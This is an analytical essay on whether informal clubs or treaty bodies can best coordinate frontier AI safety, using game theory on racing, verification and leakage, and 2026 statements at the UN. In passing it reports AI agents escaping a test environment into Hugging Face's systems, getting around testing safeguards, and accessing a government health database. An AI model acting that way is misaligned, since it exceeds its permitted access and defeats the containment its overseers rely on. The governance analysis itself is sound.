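# Informal Clubs and Treaty Bodies for Coordinating Frontier AI Safety

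## What informal clubs and treaty bodies are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that developers build on them. Governments and companies coordinate on its safety mostly through small groups that are not based on a treaty and have few or no powers of their own. On 21 September 2026, one such group, made up of twenty-two leaders and ministers from twenty states and the European Commission, signed a short statement asking for a more formal arrangement. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on the Finnish president's website.

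The Call for Control makes three demands. Companies should write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. Governments should develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (outside checks that a party keeps its promises) and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

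A group with no legal standing asked for a body that would presumably have some. The signatories were cautious. They asked others to explore the idea, but set no date and took on no duty themselves. They described an institution that could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but did not ask for it to have the power to stop the model. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) presented the statement as a call for binding safety measures. That fits the word "mandatory" in the demand on companies but leaves open who would make the measures binding. In the same week, the heads of major AI firms also pleaded with the UN for controls, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

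Some of the people who now work through informal groups also want a formal organisation. Whether states should found one by treaty or make better use of the groups they already have depends on what they want it to do, and the answer may well differ from task to task.

### Consent, ratification and delegated power

An informal club is a small group of governments, companies or both that coordinates by consent, without a treaty and usually without powers of its own. Its members make soft law, which consists of written commitments that states or companies accept but are not legally obliged to keep.

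A good example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which connects AI safety institutes. An AI safety institute is a government body, whatever it is now called, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, lists nine countries and the European Union as members. The American institute is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) stated in February that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of AI evaluation. That is legitimate, since each institute answers to its own government. Other members can persuade an institute but cannot instruct it.

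A treaty body is an organisation, committee or conference of parties that states create by a binding agreement. Creating one takes several steps, and people often mistake an early step for the last. A government signs a treaty to show that it accepts the text and intends to go further, but for most treaties signature alone does not impose the main duties. A state takes on those duties by ratifying the treaty, usually after its parliament approves. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, which for many treaties happens after a set number of ratifications.

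The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights shows how long the gap between signing a treaty and being bound by it can be. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed twenty states and the EU as signatories, the earliest from September 2024. Only the EU had ratified, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. The entry gave no date of entry into force, so the convention still bound nobody twenty-five months after the first signatures.

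A secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, keep records and chase late reports for a body's members. The Network has less than a full secretariat, with one member, Britain, acting as coordinator. Delegated power is authority that members give a body to act without asking each of them again. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the treaty organisation that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, has considerable delegated power. States that accept its safeguards admit its inspectors, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council.

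A treaty does not automatically create a secretariat or delegate power. States can ratify a convention that creates only an occasional conference, and an informal group can hire a capable permanent staff. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force as precedents for an organisation that would set AI safety standards and possibly monitor compliance. The first two were founded by treaty, but the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and whose members inspect and grade one another, was not. Legal form is therefore a weaker guide to a body's strength than one might expect, and it is worth asking separately what staff and powers the members have given it.

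### Size and legal form are separate choices

A group's size does not determine whether it is informal or based on a treaty. For example, three states can sign a treaty with one another, and 193 can hold a discussion that binds none of them. The word "minilateral" makes size and formality easy to confuse, but it describes only size. It means involving only the few states that are needed to deal with a problem, or that the founders believe are needed.

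Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, keep the two choices apart. In their account the membership of a body may be universal, minilateral or multistakeholder (with companies and civil society groups as formal members), while its commitments may be binding or voluntary. Reduced to size and legal form, the possibilities look like this:

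| | Few members | Many members |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal** | The Network: ten members, no treaty | The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: open to all UN member states, no power to bind them |
| **Treaty-based** | The Council of Europe convention on AI: 21 signatories, not in force on 23 October 2026 | The IAEA: about 180 member states, with inspectors. AI has no equivalent |

Two of these examples do not fit their categories neatly. The UN is a treaty organisation, but its General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue by resolution, so states did not have to ratify anything to take part. The Council of Europe convention has few signatories so far, though these include countries far from Europe, such as Japan and Uruguay, and more could sign. It is the nearest thing AI has to a small treaty regime, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than frontier safety.

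The table also leaves out company membership. Only states and some international organisations, such as the EU, can ratify a treaty of this kind, but a company can join a club on the same footing as a government. This matters more for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons because private firms build the models and know most about them. A treaty applies to those firms indirectly, through the laws each state passes to implement it.

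AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, though there have been proposals for one for years. Three founders of OpenAI suggested an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. Klein and Patrick wrote in March 2024 that the search for a single institution had already faded because the problems were too varied, the relevant actors too different and relations between the major powers too difficult. They expected a "regime complex" instead, in which many bodies overlap and none has authority over the others. They saw an advantage in being able to choose different members for different issues and to make progress before anyone could negotiate a treaty. But they worried that it would leave gaps and duplicate work, and that a dissatisfied government could turn to a friendlier forum or set up a rival.

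Their prediction that there would be many bodies has held up well. The Call for Control suggests that they dismissed the single institution too early, at least as an aspiration, although its signatories also asked UN members to build on what exists.

### Four jobs

Much disagreement about "global AI governance" arises because people have different tasks in mind. Ho and colleagues list eight international functions, from supporting safety research to controlling the ingredients of dangerous systems. Klein and Patrick list four: scientific understanding, standards, access to benefits and collective security. For frontier safety, the choice between clubs and treaty bodies depends on four tasks.

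- **Agreeing how to measure models.** Two institutes that test the same model with different settings, or score its answers differently, can reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous. Common methods let each use the other's results. The Network works on this, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, announced its first joint guidance for outside evaluators.
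- **Passing on warnings.** A developer or government that discovers a serious incident, or an unexpected and dangerous ability in a model, tells others who could suffer from it or who run similar systems.
- **Setting standards.** Members agree what a developer should do, for example which tests to run before release or how to protect a model from theft, and help companies and regulators to put it into practice.
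- **Limiting dangerous development.** Members hold back from building or spreading certain systems, or restrict the models, chips and data that go into them, and find some way to check that others do the same.

Ho and colleagues' 2023 list has no separate entry for incident warnings, but the Call for Control includes them. Both papers also include sharing the benefits of AI, which is not one of the four jobs above because it is more a development task than a safety task. It comes up again under legitimacy because it affects whether poorer states will accept a set of rules.

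Some of these jobs require greater commitments from members than others. Ho and colleagues matched their eight functions to the problems that each might address. They judged that common standards would help make development safe but would not help with the geopolitical risks of AI, for which they looked to monitoring and control of inputs. Agreeing on testing standards would presumably not stop a government from fearing that it will lose a race, but evidence that its rivals are also holding back might. The only existing input controls they could cite in 2023 were the export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands applied to China. These were national measures that China had not agreed to, and limits that rivals accept for themselves are much harder to establish.

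### Four tests

A body can do one of these jobs well and fail at another, so judging clubs or treaties in general is not very useful. Four tests make the comparison more exact.

**Speed** is the time between members recognising a problem and acting on an agreed response. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a body does well if it can agree a text, and later revise it, before the models it covers are out of date. Ho and colleagues already doubted that an international organisation could keep its standards up to date with the technology. A fair measure for a treaty runs until it has entered into force and any new staff have started work. For a club, it runs until members do what they agreed, because leaders can publish a declaration in an afternoon and then ignore it.

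**Legitimacy** concerns whether those affected by a decision have good reason to accept it. They might have had a vote, a chance to object, or a published route to membership. They should at least be able to find out who decided and why. One sign of legitimacy is that countries outside the group adopt its rules without pressure. Broad membership helps but is not enough, because a forum can include every state while a few of them make the real decisions elsewhere.

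**Information sharing** works well if members disclose facts that could harm them, such as a bad test result, an unpatched weakness or an accident at a national champion, and those facts reach the people who can act on them in time. It is easy to overrate because clubs publish a great deal. Members need not publish everything. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible in a paper that AISI summarised, but it would withhold test material on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Small groups may find it easier to trust each other with such material, though that needs evidence.

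**Enforcement** means that someone notices a broken promise and the party that broke it loses something it values. By this standard a treaty without verification scores badly, whatever its legal force. A club can score better than its lack of powers suggests if it gives members something worth having, such as access to models or chips, and can take it away. Enforcement matters most for limits on development, where a careful state that slows down alone may let a careless one take the lead. It matters much less for measurement, since an institute that uses poor methods mainly spoils its own results.

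Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. Admitting more states may make a group more legitimate, but it may also slow the group down, and it lets more people see sensitive findings. A treaty that takes years to enter into force may be worth the wait if it brings inspectors, but may not be if it brings only an annual meeting.

### The main bodies in December 2026

Three of the groups in the register below made news in the second half of 2026. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November. Nichols (2026) reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Canada had joined other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web (2026) counted six countries and ten companies. A week later, in *UAE signs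 San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, Combs (2026) covered a separate declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, signed by officials from ten states. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a much larger voluntary group in *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*.

The register includes declarations, which are texts rather than organisations, because much of the coordination between leaders takes this form. Only one entry is based on an AI treaty.

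| Body or declaration | Members | Legal form | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Informal club | Agree how to measure models |
| Call for Control | Leaders and ministers from 20 states and the European Commission at launch; open to others | Political declaration | Press for testing, incident reports and a new institution |
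| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Soft law | Promote outside testing and shared alerts |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten states, including the US, the UK, India and Japan | Political declaration | Limit the transfer and misuse of sensitive technology |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7 countries and the EU | Voluntary code of conduct | Set standards for developers, who can report on their practices through the OECD |
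| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier AI companies | Industry non-profit | Share safety practices and warnings between companies |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 members | Voluntary alliance | Propose security guidelines |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies | Voluntary technical standards | Set standards |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN member states | General Assembly resolution | Discuss governance; no power to set binding rules |
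| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | General Assembly resolution | Assess the evidence on risks and opportunities |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed by 20 states and the EU; ratified by the EU alone on 23 October 2026 | Treaty, not in force on that date | Set duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

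## Identifying the problem and the states that must take part

Almost none of the bodies in the register can punish a member that breaks its word. This hardly matters for jobs where no member would gain by doing so, but for others it is probably the main weakness of the whole arrangement. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple way to tell these jobs apart. The method is to list what each side gets from every combination of choices and look for a side that would do better by breaking the agreement. The scores in the two games below are invented, and only their order and rough proportions matter.

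### Shared test methods

Suppose two governments' institutes test the same AI models, and each must choose between method A and method B. If they choose the same method, each can rely on the other's results and gets a payoff of 4. If they choose different methods, each has to repeat work or guess what the other's figures mean, and gets a payoff of 1.

| | Second institute uses A | Second institute uses B |
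|---|---|---|
| **First institute uses A** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **First institute uses B** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Once both institutes use A, no enforcement is needed, because an institute that switched to B alone would reduce its payoff from 4 to 1. The difficulty comes earlier, when neither institute knows what the other will choose. If the first thinks the second will use A with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from A and p + 4(1 − p) from B, so A is better whenever p is above one half. A joint exercise or a published guide could well raise p above one half, and a club can produce either without a treaty.

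Real institutes may also disagree about which method is better. Suppose an institute gets 5 when both use its favourite and 3 when both use the other's. They will argue for longer, but the institute that loses the argument will still use the agreed method, because it would get only 1 if the two used different methods.

A shared method does not guarantee honest results, though. An institute that finds a dangerous flaw in its own country's leading model may gain by keeping quiet about it, and this is a different strategic problem from agreeing on a method.

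### Limits on development

Suppose two states can each limit a dangerous kind of AI development or race ahead with it. If both limit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, since neither gains a lead and both carry more risk. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | Second state limits | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
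| **First state races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first state does better by racing, whatever the second does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the second limits, and 1 instead of 0 if the second races. The second state reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both limited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a signed promise to limit does not by itself change the payoffs.

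What can change the outcome is repetition. If the two states face the same choice again and again, a state that cheats now may lose the other's restraint later. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. Suppose that the other side discovers a breach after k periods and then never limits again. Keeping the agreement is worth

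3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

Cheating brings 5 in each of the first k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth

(5 − 4d^k) / (1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 0.5. The other side must therefore discover the breach while the cheat still values payoffs at that point at least half as much as payoffs today. With d = 0.9, detection can take up to six periods, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48. With d = 0.7, it can take only one, because 0.7² is 0.49.

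The 0.5 comes from the scores. It is the extra gain from racing alone rather than limiting together (5 − 3), divided by the extra gain from racing alone rather than racing together (5 − 1). Other beliefs about the race give other thresholds, and the longest tolerable delay changes a good deal:

| Weight on the next period (d) | Scores as above (threshold 0.5) | Racing alone brings a decisive lead: 9 for the racer, −4 for the other (threshold 0.75) | A shared race is worse: 0 for each, −1 for limiting alone (threshold 0.4) |
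|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 periods | 5 periods | 17 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods | 2 periods | 8 periods |
| 0.8 | 3 periods | 1 period | 4 periods |
| 0.7 | 1 period | No delay is short enough | 2 periods |

The third column is the worrying case for frontier AI. A government that expects the winner of the race to gain a lasting advantage will be tempted to cheat unless its rival's inspectors would catch it very quickly. It may also give later periods less weight, because d includes the chance that they happen at all. If d would otherwise be 0.9 but each period carries a 20% chance that someone wins the race permanently, the effective weight falls to 0.72, and the tolerable delay under the original scores falls from six periods to two.

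### Where the calculation stops working

The result shows that restraint can last but does not guarantee that it will. If two states each expect the other to race, both will race indefinitely, and neither can do better by stopping alone. States therefore need some negotiation even where detection is fast.

The calculation also depends on the states not knowing when the limits will end. If both knew that the limits would lapse on a fixed date, each would race in the final period because it would have no future cooperation to lose. Knowing that, each would have no reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the first. But actual agreements with expiry dates often survive, presumably because governments expect to renew them.

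In this model, detection is slow but perfectly accurate. If inspectors raised a false alarm in 5% of periods, and a single alarm ended the agreement permanently, cooperation between two honest states would last 20 periods on average. A workable agreement probably needs a way to question an alarm and a response milder than permanent collapse, although a milder response would be less effective at deterring violations.

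The threat to race after a breach must also be believable. In the table it is, because a state whose rival races gets 1 if it races too and 0 if it limits. But someone who thinks a shared race would probably end in disaster may rank it below being left behind. The game is then chicken. Each state would rather give way than race against a determined rival, so each has a reason to look determined, and the threat to race becomes a bluff that the other state may test.

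With more than two states, it is harder to tell who cheated, and a state that responds to one cheater by racing also harms the states that complied. The states may also differ in what they stand to lose, since a state in the lead may think it loses more from a joint limit than the state behind does. If joint restraint is worth only 2 to the leader, its threshold rises to 0.75, and at d = 0.9 it will keep to the agreement only if the other side would discover a breach within two periods.

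Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, objects to a starting point like this one. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quoted him telling the Council in September that "The race is not a law of nature." He added that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and that they can. He is right that nobody has to take the scores as given, and he called for governments to license frontier AI. If a state made its own developers bear a loss of 3 for racing without a licence, and counted that loss as its own, racing alone would bring 2 and racing together −2, so limiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But each government would still have to be willing to impose the loss on its own companies when a rival might not. National licensing therefore mostly moves the dilemma from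 companies to governments.

The other two jobs, warning others of incidents and setting standards, fall between these games. A warning mostly helps others and can embarrass whoever gives it, so it requires more than good will but less than inspections. Standards pose a problem similar to that of shared test methods when they are easy to follow, and to that of limits on development when they are burdensome.

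### What legal form can change

Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), treat law as a matter of degree. International rules vary in obligation (how far they legally bind), precision (how exactly they define what states must do) and delegation (how far states let someone else interpret and apply them). Hard law is strong on all three, and weakening any of them produces a form of soft law. Hard law makes promises more believable and helps settle later disputes over what the parties agreed, but it takes longer to negotiate and restricts governments more than soft law does. Soft law also lets states learn about a problem before they commit themselves.

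These three features affect the second game in different ways. Delegation to inspectors shortens k. Precision makes it clearer what counts as a breach, which should reduce false alarms. Obligation helps only to the extent that a government that breaks the law faces consequences in its own courts or damage to its reputation. A binding AI treaty with vague duties and no inspectors would change little for the two racing states.

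Abbott and Snidal's account gives reasons for both hard and soft law on frontier AI. The temptation to cheat on limits is strong, which favors hard law. But nobody knows which capabilities will matter in three years, and such uncertainty is one of their main reasons for soft law. An agreement could impose firm duties to admit inspectors and report tests while leaving the technical thresholds to a committee that can revise them. It would then start with strong delegation and add some of the precision later.

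Vabulas and Snidal, in *Organization without delegation* (2013), study the groups that states form without a treaty. They define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a group of states that openly share an expectation about its purpose and meet regularly, but have no independent secretariat. States prefer such groups when they want speed, flexibility and little bureaucracy, for example in a crisis, and when they want to keep control of their own information. Formal organisations do better when states need firm commitments or have a long programme to carry out.

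Control of information matters most for limits on AI. A club in which each member decides what to disclose works well for two testing institutes, but it also helps a state that is secretly racing to hide it. Any agreement that depends on a short k must take some of that control away from its members, whether or not it is founded on a treaty.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep most of their treaties because the treaties require little of them. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply and seldom punish one another, and who had concluded that enforcement matters little. High compliance with an existing agreement therefore may not show that inspectors are unnecessary. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what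 they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements offer more to gain from cheating, so they need more enforcement.

In a shallow version of the pact in the second game, both states would give up only their most reckless projects. Each gets 1.5 if both comply, and a cheat gets 1.7 instead of 5. The threshold falls to about 0.29, so with d = 0.9 the pact can hold even if detection takes eleven periods. Compliance would probably be excellent, but each state would gain only 0.5 over an open race, compared with 2 from the deeper limits. Even if most signatories keep a voluntary AI commitment, its effect depends on what they would have done without it.

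### How few members are enough

The case for small groups usually starts with Moisés Naím's essay *Minilateralism* (2009). After years of failed global talks on trade and climate, Naím proposed bringing together the smallest number of countries needed to have the largest possible effect on a problem, which he put at about twenty for both trade and climate. He expected excluded countries to complain, but argued that a small deal could become the foundation of a larger one.

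Under this rule, membership depends on the task. Two institutes that agree on a test method benefit even if a hundred others ignore it. But outsiders can undo limits by doing more of what the members have stopped doing, perhaps because customers, investors or researchers move to them. This effect is called leakage.

In a hypothetical case, members of a club carry out 60% of the world's risky AI development and outsiders carry out 40%. The members halve theirs, which would cut the world total by 30% if outsiders changed nothing. But outsiders replace a third of that cut, increasing their development from 40% to 50% of the original total, so the world total falls by only 20%.

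The effect on safety could be smaller still. If each unit of development outside the club is three times as risky as a unit inside it, total risk starts at 60 + 3 × 40 = 180. After the limits it is 30 + 3 × 50 = 180, so the members have halved their development without reducing total risk.

Adding the right members makes the total cut larger and probably reduces leakage. Suppose the club covers 90% of risky development and again halves its share. If outsiders still replaced a third of the cut, the total would fall by 30%. But they would have to grow from 10 points to 25, which is much harder than growing from 40 to 50, so they would probably replace a smaller fraction. How quickly outsiders could expand matters more than how many there are.

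For some dangers, the share of AI development a club covers is the wrong measure of whether it includes the right members. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, one careless release would be enough to create the danger, however well other developers behaved. A club meant to prevent this must include every developer able to build such a model, or have some way to keep those outside it from getting the chips and data they need.

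### Who holds frontier models

By this test, few states must take part in limits on frontier AI. American companies make the strongest publicly available models. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so public rankings may understate their lead.

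Chinese developers come next. They make the best open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), which are some months behind the leading American ones. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) called the United States and China "the two dominant players in AI development" and noted that they disagree about whether AI needs global guardrails.

The American lead of some months over China is much shorter than most treaty negotiations. If American companies stopped at today's level and Chinese ones carried on, the Americans would lose their lead within months, which is roughly the situation the table scores as 0 and 5. The gap also limits how long a restriction on American models can keep a capability rare, because an open-weight developer may soon publish something similar, and no government can recall files that people have already copied.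 A club that set limits without China would therefore have a serious leakage problem from the start.

The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could be essential to a club that controls chips, even though they have no leading frontier developer. The Netherlands and Japan supply chipmaking equipment that is hard to replace, and Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

### Who signed the Call for Control

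The signatories of the Call for Control come mostly from outside this short list. The page of the President of the Republic of Finland lists twenty-two names, which are those of the president of the European Commission and of leaders and ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (two names), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for others to endorse, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

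Neither the United States nor China signed. Stanciuc also noted that Britain, France, Japan and India were absent. Only half of the Network's ten members appear on the Finnish list: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission president, the EU.

The three requests are split between the two games. Those addressed to companies and governments are mostly about measuring and warning, and twenty middle-sized states could start on them together. They include the wish that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. The proposed institution belongs to the other game because it would enable verification, which matters most for limits. Limits depend on the consent of the states that did not sign.

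The Call's signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They were probably thinking of their own exposure, since frontier models can harm states that do not build them. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, one of the signatories, disclosed two days after the Call that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

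The signatories have some leverage as customers, as hosts of data centres and, in the Dutch case, as suppliers. But they do so little frontier development that they cannot limit it by limiting their own. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, the Call has almost no depth for the governments that signed it. All of them could comply perfectly without any change in what the leading developers do.

### What states and companies told the Security Council

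On 23 September 2026, two days after the Call, the states that matter most for limits all attended a ministerial meeting of the UN Security Council. France convened it as the Council's president for that month. Stanciuc, citing the monitoring group Security Council Report, called it the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In its own investigation, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

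The American position was the clearest. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance structures (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. This was settled policy; in February he had told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September he offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead.

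China's ambassador, Fu Cong, by contrast, criticised exclusive "small circles" (小圈子) in technology that force countries to choose sides, and wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) that he also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for a framework with broad consensus. He said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he described as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Fu had spoken of the UN in similar terms in the summer, when China Daily (2026) reported that China would work through it on the principles of openness and open-source cooperation.

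Fu's remarks do not establish that China supports the institution that the Call for Control describes. Fu spoke about access, representation and coordinated rules. The word "multilateral" does not specify what members must do, and nothing in Xinhua's account commits China to let outsiders inspect its developers. China may well want a broad forum with light duties, which would suit its interests as the state some months behind in frontier AI.

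Russia's deputy ambassador did not want inspectors or company members. In another Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) paraphrase him as saying that people must keep control of AI, that each state should decide on its own controls, and that dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would give every participant a veto, and keeping the dialogue intergovernmental would exclude the mixed groups of states and companies that do much of the current work on frontier safety.

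Britain and France had not signed the Call, yet both asked for more than either superpower did, which suggests that a missing signature is poor evidence that a government opposes a declaration's aims. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the company heads were warning that it "cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world". He wanted a single set of global standards, which Britain plans to pursue through the G20. Borenstein and Peltz report that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the atom and said that "the international community must now regulate AI". 尚 and 谭 add that he urged states to make common rules within the UN and to strengthen safeguards and supervision.

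The heads of three American companies also spoke, and two of them asked for the kind of coordination that their own government had refused. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities among governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts.

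Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if badly managed. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed systems that let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a notification system for serious incidents. The weapons ban would be shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because most states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, but it might still be useful if it led to checks on models. His verification proposal is deeper, since it is the only one that would directly shorten k.

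According to Central News Agency's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026), Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as needed to make each new system safe, and Altman said that the industry must not refuse to slow down merely because the benefits are so large. Neither statement would help a rival much. Anthropic would decide for itself when slowing down was needed, so an outsider could hardly tell when it had broken the promise.

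Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that had been the victim in July, worried instead about the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their agents did, and he wanted more open-source AI. Sharing records would help with warnings, but more open-source AI would make limits on development harder to apply, since wider access to capable models increases the number of people any limit would have to cover.

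The UN Security Council could in principle impose duties on all member states, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. The Council therefore cannot set binding limits as long as the United States continues to oppose them.

### Would the United States and China be enough?

One response is to give up on large groups and seek an agreement between the two states that matter most, the United States and China. Under Naím's rule they are a natural pair for setting limits, because nearly all the leading developers answer to one government or the other. Two parties can also monitor each other more easily than twenty can. Such an agreement is compatible with the two governments' actions, though not with all their statements. Kratsios rejected global governance and Fu rejected small circles, but their governments had been discussing a channel for notifying each other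 of AI incidents.

An agreement to exchange notices, however, commits states to much less than an agreement to limit development, so it is little evidence of whether they could agree to limits. Joint limits would make American companies give up a lead, but not Chinese ones, so the two sides would not value restraint equally. The US government would also have to restrict companies it has so far declined to restrict, and both governments would need a way to detect breaches soon after they happen.

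Even a successful two-state agreement would weaken with time. At first, few outsiders could replace the development the two states gave up, so leakage should be low. But French and Canadian companies already build advanced models, and researchers, money and data centres can move. As chips improve and methods spread, more developers will be able to reach the limit the two states have agreed on. The two states could delay this by restricting chips, but they would need the cooperation of at least the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan.

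The United States and China are probably both necessary for an agreement on limits, and might be sufficient for the first year or two. Neither is necessary for shared test methods, which any group of competent institutes can start developing, though an agreement that excluded the makers of the leading models would have less to test. Warnings require more than these two states from the first day, because Australia would not have learned through a private channel between Washington and Beijing that an agent had been inside its health database.

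## Choosing a legal form and estimating how long it takes

States that need one another's cooperation may still disagree about its legal form. The usual argument for a club is speed, because leaders can generally agree on a declaration at one summit, while a treaty takes years. But it takes more time to start work under an agreed text and to change behavior, so the table separates three intervals: from the proposal to an agreed text, from the text to a working body, and from there to a change in what a developer or government does.

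| | Proposal to agreed text | Text to working body | Working body to changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration** | 21 weeks (7 June to 1 November 2023) | 1 day, to an institute that Britain set up by itself | About 6 months, to the institute's first published tests (May 2024) |
| **Seoul Declaration** | 6½ months (1 November 2023 to 21 May 2024) | 6 months, to the Network's first meeting (20 November 2024) | None for three institutes, which had already run a joint trial; no clear date for developers |
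| **Paris summit statement** | 15 months (1 November 2023 to 11 February 2025) | No body for frontier safety | Nothing to measure |
| **New Delhi declaration** | 12 months (February 2025 to February 2026) | No body for frontier safety | Nothing to measure |
| **Paris Call** | 7 weeks (21 September to 9 November 2026) | The text creates no body | Nothing to measure yet |
| **Council of Europe convention** | 29 months (4 April 2022 to 5 September 2024) | At least 29 months (1 February 2027 at the earliest) | Up to 2 more years, to the first compulsory reports |

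The starting dates are not strictly comparable. For the four summits, the starting date is when the host country became public. The Paris Call has no announced proposal date, so I count from the Call for Control, which its signatories cite as groundwork. For the convention, I count from the first meeting of the committee that negotiated it, which makes the treaty look faster than it was. Work on whether to have a convention began in December 2019, and the first interval is 57 months if counted from then.

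### Four summits

Rishi Sunak's government announced the first summit in June 2023. On 1 November the EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain launched its AI safety institute the next day, and by the following May the institute had published test results for five models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that Britain had been funding for months, not out of the declaration, so its speed makes the club look faster than it was. The summit's joint product was an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and its interim version took six and a half months.

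The Seoul summit is better evidence for clubs. Ten countries and the EU agreed on a declaration and a statement on cooperation in safety science there in May 2024, and the Network first met six months later. Several of these governments only had to connect institutes that already had staff and budgets.

The next two summits attracted more signatures but did less for frontier safety. About sixty states and organisations signed the Paris statement of February 2025, but Britain and the United States did not. A new US president had taken office three weeks earlier. At New Delhi a year later, more than eighty states and organisations endorsed a declaration. The United States endorsed it even though Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit, presumably because the declaration was voluntary.

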